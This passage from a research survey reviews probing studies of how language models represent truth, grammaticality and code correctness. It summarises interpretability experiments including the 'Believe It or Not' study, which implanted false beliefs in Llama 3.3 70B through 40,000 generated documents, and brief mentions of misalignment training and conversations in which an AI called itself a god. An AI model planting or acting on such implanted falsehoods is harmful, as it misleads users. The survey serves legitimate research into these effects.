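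A linear probe can't use this difference before normalisation. At that point the hidden state is the sum of a contribution from the subject and a contribution from the attribute, so the probe's score is too. The scores of France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo therefore add up to the same total as those of France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris. If both true pairs score above the cutoff, the two false pairs can't both score below it.

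Normalisation divides the hidden state by its length, which lets a probe detect the difference in length. Suppose the hidden state also contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position. Averaging two tokens halves the leftover numbers, so the length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for a true statement and $\sqrt{2 + 4 \times 0.25} \approx 1.73$ for a false one. After division, the position entry is 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate them using that entry alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separation exists in this model with normalisation but not without it.

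The same normalisation step changes the model's confidence in the next attribute. At the second subject, the model retrieves that subject's attribute. After a true statement, the hidden state contains little else, so the retrieved attribute keeps a high score and the prediction is sharp. After a false statement, the leftover numbers make the hidden state longer, and normalisation shrinks every score. The first subject's attribute hasn't cancelled either, so it ties for the highest score. After "France, Tokyo, Churchill's nationality", the model assigns equal probability to "Paris" and "British". The ideal prediction would be spread evenly over all attributes, but an even split between these two still gives a much lower loss than certainty about "British".

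Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models in which every parameter could change. In these models, a subject and its correct attribute acquired roughly opposite embeddings along their main direction of variation, so the two again nearly cancelled when averaged. A probe performed at chance before normalisation but succeeded after it.

### Facts first, truth later

The main fully trained model learned 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of examples true. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of true examples. It was just as confident after a false statement, where that prediction was nearly always wrong. A probe at the second subject began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. This separation appeared abruptly, at about the same time as the model became less confident after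 false statements.

The order makes sense in terms of code length. Memorising the facts reduces the code length of an attribute from 9 bits to about 0.17, while inferring $T$ saves only another 0.08. Inferring $T$ also requires a stored attribute for comparison. Higher truth rates delayed the signal, as a smaller saving would suggest, but the signal still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false.

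The probe's performance also depended on the model's capacity. At the end of training, its AUC at the second subject was between 0.75 and 0.96 for models with 64 to 256 numbers in each hidden state and 512 to 4,096 subjects, but close to 0.5 with only 32 numbers. At the first attribute, where a wrong statement first becomes recognisable, the AUC never exceeded 0.62. Most of these one-layer models made the comparison at the second subject, where it could improve the next prediction. With three layers, the model made the comparison at the attribute and then copied the result forward in four of five training runs.

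### When every statement is true

If every training example is true, inferring $T$ does not help the model, but the theory still predicts that the cancellation will develop in the simplest model. Normalisation fixes the total length of the hidden state, so anything left over from the first statement weakens the prediction of the second attribute. Training therefore favours weights that cancel the first statement. The cancellation always works on true statements because the attribute matches the stored one. When the model is tested on a false statement, the cancellation fails, and the leftover numbers distinguish that statement from a true one. In this case, the signal is a by-product of removing a finished statement from the hidden state. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed that this model separates true from false statements after training on true examples alone.

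The fully trained models did not develop the signal on all-true data. Their attention could change during training, and they learned to attend only to the current subject. This is a simpler way to remove the first statement's influence, but it leaves the model with nothing to compare. A further calculation shows that training pushes attention toward the current subject when every example is true. The calculation doesn't explain why attention stays on the earlier tokens when a few examples are false, although the benefit of inferring $T$ is an obvious possible explanation.

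The all-true corpus is an imperfect test of that idea because it removes both the saving and the false statements. A cleaner test would keep the false statements but decide the truth of the two statements in each example independently. Every fact and error would be as common as before, but the first statement would no longer help to predict the second. If fully trained models encode truth because of the saving, the signal should disappear. The published experiments used only a perfect link between statements, but weaker links could be tested in the same way. If half of all statements were true and neighbours shared a truth value 75% of the time, the saving would fall from 1 bit to 0.19 bits.

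### Compression, data and comparison in one signal

The signal in the fully trained models fits all three explanations, since it shortens the code, depends on a regularity in the data and comes from a comparison. It supports only a limited version of the compression explanation, because the code is shorter due to the link between neighbouring statements, and it would also be shorter if the false attributes followed a consistent rule, like Krestnikov's coherent errors. The support for reasoning is also limited, because the comparison works only for facts the model has stored, so the model can't use it to assess a statement about an unfamiliar subject.

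Real facts also constrain each other in ways the toy corpus omits. If Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris is in Europe, and a model could use such inferences to reject a false statement about a city it knows little about. Real errors are also not uniformly random, as people confuse Sydney with Canberra more often than with Oslo. Ravfogel and colleagues present their circuit as one way a truth signal can arise, probably not the only one.

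### Tests on natural language

To get closer to ordinary text, Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by substituting another attribute of the same kind, and paired statements that were either both true or both false. They then trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on one kind of fact at a time. These models also memorised the facts first, then separated true from false, and became less confident after false statements. By the end of training, the final layer separated true and false statements almost perfectly. However, because each model learned only one kind of fact, these results can't show whether a single signal would cover capitals, languages and occupations alike.

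False context also affected Llama-3-8B, an existing model. When it completed a statement about the language a person speaks, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements of the same kind than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but false statements are also surprising, and a model might become less certain after any surprising text. Placing unlikely but true statements first would test that alternative.

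Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether the direction that separates true from false in Llama-3-8B affects its answers. They subtracted the mean hidden state for false statements from the mean for true ones at layer 11, then steered the model by adding three times this difference to its hidden states there. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. The result may not extend to a general truth direction, since the Llama direction came from a single kind of fact. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made correct answers more likely relative to incorrect ones, but steering along a direction shared by many kinds made performance slightly worse.

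Released copies of Pythia-6.9B, saved throughout its training, show how the signal develops in a larger model. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones (the difference in entropy).

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
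|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The two phases are much less distinct in Pythia than in the toy model. The truth signal and the response to false context developed while Pythia was still memorising facts, perhaps because training kept introducing new ones. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and there was no evidence that normalisation created it. The toy circuit therefore describes Pythia poorly, even if training rewards both models for tracking truth in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change in a newer model, OLMo-3 7B, where the error of a truth probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage.

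Real models may need more layers partly because of negation. To classify "Paris is not the capital of Japan", a model has to detect the mismatch between Paris and Japan and then reverse its answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two directions. The first classifies affirmative sentences correctly but negated sentences incorrectly, while the second, more general direction classifies both correctly. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in hidden states and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

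### The persona account

A model could also predict whether a text is truthful from who seems to have written it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group truthful sources into a *persona*, a cluster of writers with similar beliefs and styles. A formal style might then suggest a truthful source before the text states any facts. The toy corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues has no such clues, so the model has to check a statement.

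Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A probe on the question alone predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits unequal classes) of about 65%. Alpaca had not yet answered, so the probe must have detected something other than the answer, such as the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

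Further training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia and search questions did not help. This suggests that many answers depend on a shared factor, which could be a persona. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and the model may have partly learned to say "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, which helps check for this, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

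Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations from invented agents. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Each equation began with its agent's name. In one corpus, two agents mostly used the true meanings of all operators and two mostly used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Probes predicted truthfulness on new operators better when the agents formed consistent groups. With such groups, the model also extended an agent's truthfulness to an operator the agent had never used in training. Without consistent groups, the model predicted that the most truthful agent would be wrong about the new operator, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about it.

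The models seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. At the equals sign, probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, whether the agent was truthful or not. Accuracy stayed below 50% for unrelated answers. But only the researchers' labels mark one group as truthful, and swapping them would leave the training text unchanged, so the signal can only represent which group an agent belongs to. Joshi and colleagues also made the two meanings equally hard to compute, so the experiment doesn't show whether true answers are easier to model in real text.

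Wording can't explain most of the truth probes fitted to real models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict the truth labels in Marks and Tegmark's datasets from short word sequences alone, and did little better than chance on most datasets. During training, style could still have helped models learn the signal these probes detect.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that context can change what a model represents as true. The researchers fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. Some of the training examples followed an instruction to give opposite answers, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give. The researchers then replayed conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious, or promoted the spiritual power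 of chakras and finally called itself a god. On questions about those topics, the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones. Its scores on basic science questions hardly changed. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect than a conversation.

These reversals fit the idea that a model infers from the context what kind of speaker it is modelling. They fit the toy circuit less well, since it always compares a statement with the same stored fact. A single truth bit for the whole text is too simple an explanation, because it should have affected the science questions as well. However, not every change of persona alters the truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training models to play personas did not rotate this direction much, while training that made them broadly misaligned did. In three models,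 the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was between 0.35 and 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation.

### Truth as frequency

In the toy corpus, the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. Over the 50,000 batches of the main experiment, each correct pair appears about 25,000 times, while each wrong pair appears less than once on average. As with widely repeated facts in real text, distinguishing truth from familiarity would require a wrong pair that the model has seen many times.

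Frequency affects how real models store facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear formula that converts the model's hidden state for the subject into its hidden state for the answer. They tested each formula by using it to edit a subject's hidden state and checking whether the model then gave a different subject's answer. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone.

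The linear formulas became nearly perfect once subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether this happened early or late in training. But a model can correctly recall facts that it doesn't store in this form. OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84% of stars, although the linear formula worked for only 44% and stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average.

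These results concern recall, which is only the first step of the circuit Ravfogel and colleagues describe. They suggest that the truth signal should be stronger for facts the model has seen more often, but Merullo and colleagues did not test a truth direction. They also measured how often facts occur naturally without varying it, so common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer to repeating a wrong pair many times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presupposed a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model's representation of the false claim often came to resemble its representations of true ones. The model also used the claim in related tasks and defended it against another model's arguments. So a truth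 signal can mark a falsehood as true if the training text repeats it often enough in enough contexts.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Probes could still distinguish these claims from genuine facts, and the model was more likely to abandon them under scrutiny. The correct law may be so common in the original training text that 40,000 documents can't outweigh it. Or the false law may conflict with much else the model has learned about physics, in which case the signal depends on consistency with other facts as well as frequency. Comparing false claims that contradict equally common facts, but conflict with different amounts of other knowledge, would help distinguish these explanations.

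## Grammar and code in trained language models

Widely repeated truths also take few bits to encode, so a truth probe may be detecting either truth or short code length. Grammaticality is easier to separate from code length, because many grammatical sentences are improbable and some ungrammatical ones are fairly probable. Li and Kim used this difference to test whether grammar probes detect string probability, and found that they mostly do not. The evidence from program code is less clear, because the results depend heavily on which incorrect programs the researchers used.

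### A grammar signal in 25 models

Li and Kim examined 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted class-means probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, using the last layer's hidden state at the final punctuation mark. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets, each covering one kind of grammatical contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump". BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences are much closer to correct text than the jumbled sentences in the SONAR project.

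A probe counted as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher, and at least five percentage points higher, than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. Success rates rose with model size, from 13.4% of the 67 datasets for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Probes for every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27 datasets.

A probe can count as successful without being very accurate. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim also used the probes to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair, and compared this with picking the more probable sentence. Picking the more probable sentence did up to 13.4 points better in small models, but the probes did up to 6.9 points better in some large models.

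For 40 of the datasets, annotations mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in the example above. Neither sentence contains an error before that word, so a probe that succeeded at the preceding word would have to be using something else, such as vocabulary. Probes at that position scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above the shuffled-label baseline, and Li and Kim set their five-point threshold to exclude this noise. At the marked word, probes detected errors in all 25 models. Testing the preceding word is informative only where the two sentences begin differently, because identical openings produce identical hidden states.

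Li and Kim then fitted a probe to each of the 40 datasets and tested each probe on all 40. A probe fitted to verb agreement, for example, was also tested on sentences about where words like "ever" can appear. Leaving out all tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 4.1 points at the critical word and 2.2 points at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon, by 14.0 points at the critical word and 6.6 at the end. The hidden state seems to hold more detail about the type of error when the error occurs, and a more general signal by the end of the sentence. Probes transferred somewhat better between datasets with similar sentence lengths and vocabulary, but these similarities explained little of the transfer.

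Probes fitted to English also worked to some extent in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. They succeeded almost as often as probes fitted to the language being tested in the Llama models, but far less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Unlike SONAR, these models were not explicitly trained to give translations similar representations, so the probes' transfer across languages is better evidence of a shared grammar signal.

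Wang and colleagues found similar transfer with a different kind of training data. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling a window of five tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted to this data reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for string probability, and 0.65 on Russian sentences, compared with 0.47. The probe was fitted to crude damage in English but could detect subtler errors in other languages, which suggests that it had learned more than what damaged English looks like.

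### Reversing the link with probability

Grammatical sentences are, on average, more probable than their ungrammatical counterparts, so a grammaticality probe could score well by detecting string probability. Wang and colleagues showed that this information is available to a probe. A linear formula that predicted a sentence's average log-probability per token from its final hidden state accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation.

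Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual link between grammar and probability. They fitted probes to grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%, then tested them on a separate dataset. A probe that relied on string probability would learn to treat high probability as a sign of an error, so its accuracy on ordinary sentences would fall to chance or below.

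The largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and one model's accuracy rose by 6.12 points. Li and Kim also tried the opposite selection, with probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones. This should have helped a probe that relied on probability, but accuracy changed by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded with ordinary fitting data also succeeded with the reversed data.

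Using class means makes this test demanding because a class-means probe gives weight to every number whose average differs between the two groups, whereas logistic regression can learn to ignore a misleading cue. The reversed probability cue must therefore have affected the weights to some extent, but the grammar signal was strong enough to outweigh it.

The control rules out a readout of the whole string's probability, but a probe might still detect how surprising one word is in context. How much unrelated sentences differ in probability depends heavily on their length and vocabulary. Suppose a long grammatical sentence with rare words takes 90 bits to encode, and a short ungrammatical one takes 40, of which 6 come from the error. A probe that detected those 6 bits rather than the total could pass the reversal test.

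Wang and colleagues found that their grammar probes were better than string probability at judging grammar but substantially worse at judging plausibility. If the probes detected surprise in general, they should also be good at recognising implausible sentences, which contain surprising words too. The probes' scores correlated only weakly to moderately with average log-probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark), and adding log-probability as an input to the probes brought no consistent improvement. These results don't fit a detector of surprise in general, but they might fit one that detects the particular kind of surprise that grammatical errors cause.

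### Overlap with plausibility and truth

Li and Kim also tested grammar probes on 26 datasets about other properties, including plausibility, factual truth and how easily a reader can picture a sentence. About 11% of the probes succeeded, compared with 56% when they transferred probes between grammar datasets. Probes fitted to the other properties succeeded on grammar at about the same rate as the 11%. The overlap came from a few datasets, and most showed almost none.

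Nonsense sentences are a more direct test. "The chair admires the river" is grammatical but absurd, and "The chair admire the river" is ungrammatical and absurd. A probe that detected general acceptability would tend to reject both. Li and Kim fitted probes to plausible sentences and tested them on absurd ones like these. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 points on average, and about 90% of the successful probes still succeeded.

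They then removed the overlap from the probes directly. If $\theta$ is the grammar direction and $\phi$ the direction for another property, the adjusted direction is

$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

For example, if the grammar direction is (3, 1) and the plausibility direction is (0, 2), the adjusted direction is (3, 0), which is unaffected by the plausibility number. Li and Kim removed either the average direction of all 26 datasets or the most similar direction. Neither removal made much difference, except in the smallest models. To check that the method could remove a signal, they removed the average of 26 other grammar directions, and the probes stopped working. This also showed that different grammar datasets share a direction.

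In all but the smallest models, the grammar signal does not simply reflect how many bits a sentence takes to encode or how acceptable it seems overall. Pressure to compress may still have caused the models to learn it, but probing trained models can't show whether it did.

Li and Kim suggest other possible origins. Grammatical errors may cluster in the training text, as false statements do in the corpus that Ravfogel and colleagues built. A page by someone still learning English probably contains several errors, so one error would help to predict the next. Researchers could check this in the public training data of Pythia and OLMo. The signal could also come from language lessons and linguistics papers in the training text that label sentences as ungrammatical. It is unclear how a model computes the signal and how much intermediate computation this involves.

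### Judging a finished program

Some code probes judge an existing program, while others predict whether the program a model is about to write will pass its tests. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They gave four models of seven or eight billion parameters a task and a candidate program, and scored the program by how far the model's hidden state pointed along a "correctness direction". They then tested whether the scores could pick out the one correct program among four, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

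They tried 576 combinations of method, prompt wording, hidden-state location, fitting data, benchmark and model. Only the advantage of class means over PCA held on both benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, averaging the hidden states over the program gave 71% to 77% with neutral prompt wording, while using only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, which has simpler, self-contained problems, the last token gave 65% to 75% and averaging gave 50% to 64%.

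The source of the fitting data mattered too. The table gives average results for the class-means directions.

| Programs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Correct solutions and failed attempts from another benchmark, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| A set of simple tasks generated by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
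| Solutions from the same benchmark and copies with one fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The researchers made single-fault copies to isolate correctness. An automatic tool made one small change to a working program, such as replacing $a + b$ with $a - b$ or deleting a statement, and they kept the result only if it failed the tests. The two versions therefore had the same author, style and algorithm. On new such pairs from BigCodeBench, the direction ranked the working version higher 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when used to choose the correct program from four independent candidates, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

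Part of the failure came from choosing the wrong layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using BigCodeBench candidates, the score rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. It made almost no difference when they added faulty copies with renamed variables and other harmless rewrites to the fitting data. They conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is a different skill from judging an independent attempt.

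String probability could explain both results. A small change to a working program often puts an unexpected token into otherwise predictable code, so a probe that detects improbable text would do well on the damaged copies. The failed attempts came from language models, and other language models may assign them fairly high probability. The same probe could then rank them above the correct program and score below 25%. A control like Li and Kim's would test this explanation by fitting the direction to improbable correct programs and probable incorrect ones.

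The directions fitted to each benchmark's failed attempts may reflect another cue, which is who wrote the code. In those pairs, the correct program is the benchmark's own solution and a language model generated the incorrect one, so a probe could distinguish them by detecting machine-written code. This cue is absent from the set that a language model generated entirely, and directions fitted to that set did no better than guessing on BigCodeBench. However, they scored 42.6% on HumanEval, so authorship probably isn't the whole explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite earlier results in which such directions ranked programs better than the model's token probabilities did, which suggests that string probability isn't the whole explanation either. Comparing correct and incorrect programs written by the same model would remove the authorship cue.

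### Predicting whether the next program will pass

Di Cicco probed Qwen3-4B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the probe can't have been checking a program. The label was whether the model's first attempt then passed the tests, which happened on 40.1% of the 444 tasks.

Di Cicco obtained the AUC of 0.842 after predicting each number in the hidden state from the number of prompt tokens and subtracting the prediction. More flexible models using length alone, including a small neural network, did no better than the simple baseline's 0.657. Di Cicco chose the layer and the probe's settings without using the test tasks, so the result doesn't come from picking the best of many test scores.

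Di Cicco controlled for only one property of the tasks, their length. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that detected only the tier could do very well. For example, if each tier held a third of the tasks and the model passed 80% of the easy ones, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, the overall pass rate would be 40% and the tier alone would predict success with an AUC of about 0.85. These pass rates are invented, but they show that a probe can reach an AUC of 0.842 without any information about a particular solution. Measuring the AUC separately within each tier would show how much of the signal is about difficulty.

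The result also has little bearing on the compression explanation. The hidden state is computed from the prompt, before the model writes the code that gets labeled, so the signal can't come from correct code taking fewer bits to encode.

### Separating what a program does from how it is written

To check a program by reasoning, a model would need to represent what the program does. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for such a representation in a 350-million-parameter model. They trained it from scratch on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a simulated robot that can move, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the final grids that the program produced from them, but never the grids in between.

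By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. As the model wrote each operation, Jin and Rinard probed its hidden states for the robot's position and direction, and for whether the robot faced an obstacle. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

A probe could predict the robot's positions even if the hidden states held only a list of the operations so far, because the probe might learn to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and hidden states the same but changed what the operations meant. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those positions. If the hidden states held only a list of operations, the new meanings should be as easy to decode as the old ones.

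| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were always easier to decode, which supports the view that the model represents the robot's state. The drop is largest when every operation has a new meaning, but that comparison is not quite fair because four of the five reassigned operations turn the robot, compared with two of the original five. The robot's direction therefore changes more often and may be harder to predict. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it mirrors the original task. The drops there are only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but a probe could partly work out the swapped path from the original state because the two paths are so closely related. The larger probe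 network also had the smallest drop, which would be expected if more flexible probes do more of the interpretation.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked them for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, characters from a rarely used ancient script replaced the familiar symbols.

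With one way of writing the rules, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 95% of the answers right under the normal meanings, 77% with the unfamiliar characters and only 3% with the exchanged meanings. It could often follow new rules, but rarely when they conflicted with what the symbols usually mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% to 98% with exchanged meanings on programs adapted from human-written code, but 26% to 39% on much longer, automatically generated programs. So in 2025 the best model could compute a result from rules that contradicted the regularities of its training data, at least for short programs. These tests measured answers, not hidden states, so they don't show whether a correctness probe would also follow the new rules.

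Other evidence suggests that syntax and meaning are most prominent in different layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that early layers of two code models strongly reflect surface syntax, while middle layers represent an algorithm similarly even after its variables are renamed or its code is translated into another programming language.

A probe can also read a result from a model's hidden state before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the hidden state. They also copied that state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers to see whether they produced the answer. In a seven-billion-parameter code model, the probe first gave the right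 answer an average of 10.7 layers before the remaining layers could produce it, or about 38% of the model's depth. A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right by chance at an early layer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

They also compared programs that used a loop with programs that wrote out the same steps one by one. A probe could read the answer at about the same depth in both. The difference arose later, as the model turned the answer into a usable form, so a probe alone would have missed it.

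Probes for the values in a program also need a strict baseline, because a probe may learn only which values appear in the text. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a task that resembles looking up a variable. The prompt assigned one of 25 possible tasks to each of six names, and the model had to recall the task for one name. Guessing among all 25 tasks would be right 4% of the time, and guessing among the six in the prompt 17% of the time. Probes on Pythia models with at least a billion parameters clearly beat the stricter baseline, while those on two smaller models did not.

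Ravulapalli and Chadha then tested whether changing the hidden states would change the answers. They shifted the hidden state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Early in training, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. The probe was not yet reliable at that stage, but the model could already respond to the right information, since shifting the hidden state towards the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors.

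## Factual statements and a model's own answers

Truth is harder to separate from familiarity than grammaticality is from string probability. The facts a model has learned best are mostly those repeated in its training text, and most of its correct answers are about subjects that text mentions often. A truth probe may therefore detect how strongly the model has memorized a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers have tested this possibility on statements they wrote and on answers that models generated.

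### The first truth probes

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction along which the two had opposite values, because exactly one of them is true. Any other property that negation reverses would also fit this description, such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on labeled true and false statements, then checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. They trained other probes on text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word but made no factual claim, and these were much worse at separating true from false statements. Negated statements are also a useful test, because the false ones are often more probable. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is a more likely ending than "Japan". The truth direction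 therefore does not simply track probability. It could still depend on recall, since judging either sentence requires recalling where Paris is.

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied errors in models' own answers. They detected errors best from the hidden states at the tokens of the exact answer, such as a name within a longer sentence. Their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single truth signal shared by all tasks.

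Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that the statements in early studies were also unrealistic. They generated more plausible true and false sentences from tables of data, and built other test sets from models' own answers to questions. In two open models, the earlier findings held only in part, and probes still generalised poorly to statements the models had generated. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" joins two names that rarely occur together, while a model's own false answer was probable under that model.

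### Separate directions and stronger baselines

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) proposed a geometric reason for the poor transfer. For each of fifty questions from a task, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the correct one, then averaged the differences to get a direction for that task. They did this for science questions, school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In five models with one to eight billion parameters, the three directions were nearly at right angles. No cosine similarity (0 for a right angle) exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

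Noise could produce part of this result. For the smallest Llama model, the average difference was a vector of 2,048 numbers, and its length was 8.1 times the typical spread in one of them. In units of that spread, its squared length was about 66, and noise from using only fifty questions would contribute about 2,048 / 50 ≈ 41 of that. Two directions fitted to different questions from the same task would share only the remaining 25, so their cosine would be about 25 / 66, or 0.38. The biology direction was probably even noisier. In one model it did not improve accuracy on biology questions, while the science direction improved it by 20 points. If the biology direction barely worked, its angle to the science direction is weak evidence of how the model represents correctness.

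The directions also chose answers more accurately than the model's own probabilities did, by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer separately by its average log-probability per token after the question, which depends partly on how common the answer's wording is. A stricter baseline would present the options together, labeled with letters, and measure the probability the model gives each letter. The model could then compare the options, and their wording would matter less. Without that baseline, the gains don't show that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output does.

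TruthfulQA's wording may explain why the gains were largest there. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that used six surface features of the answers, without seeing the question, picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The number of negations was the most useful feature. Because the questions are about misconceptions, an answer that denies something is often right. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA could therefore succeed by detecting denials, which would also help explain why it points away from a direction fitted to science questions.

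A weak output baseline can make any probe look good by comparison. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True" at a position where the model writes something else. For three Qwen models, this measure ranked correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and worse than chance on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Reading the model's choice between two letters at a better position raised the AUC on MMLU by 0.129.

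Hidden states can still improve error detection when the baseline is stronger. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined them with information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, although probes on the hidden states alone did better there than on the multiple-choice questions. For Qwen, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement.

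### Recalled errors look like recalled facts

If truth probes detect recall, they should miss errors that come from recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction. In the paper's example, training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may say that he was born there. Brenda Johnston rarely appears in the training text, so the model may answer "Portland" for her without any such association. Both answers are wrong, but only the one about Obama uses information the model has stored about the person.

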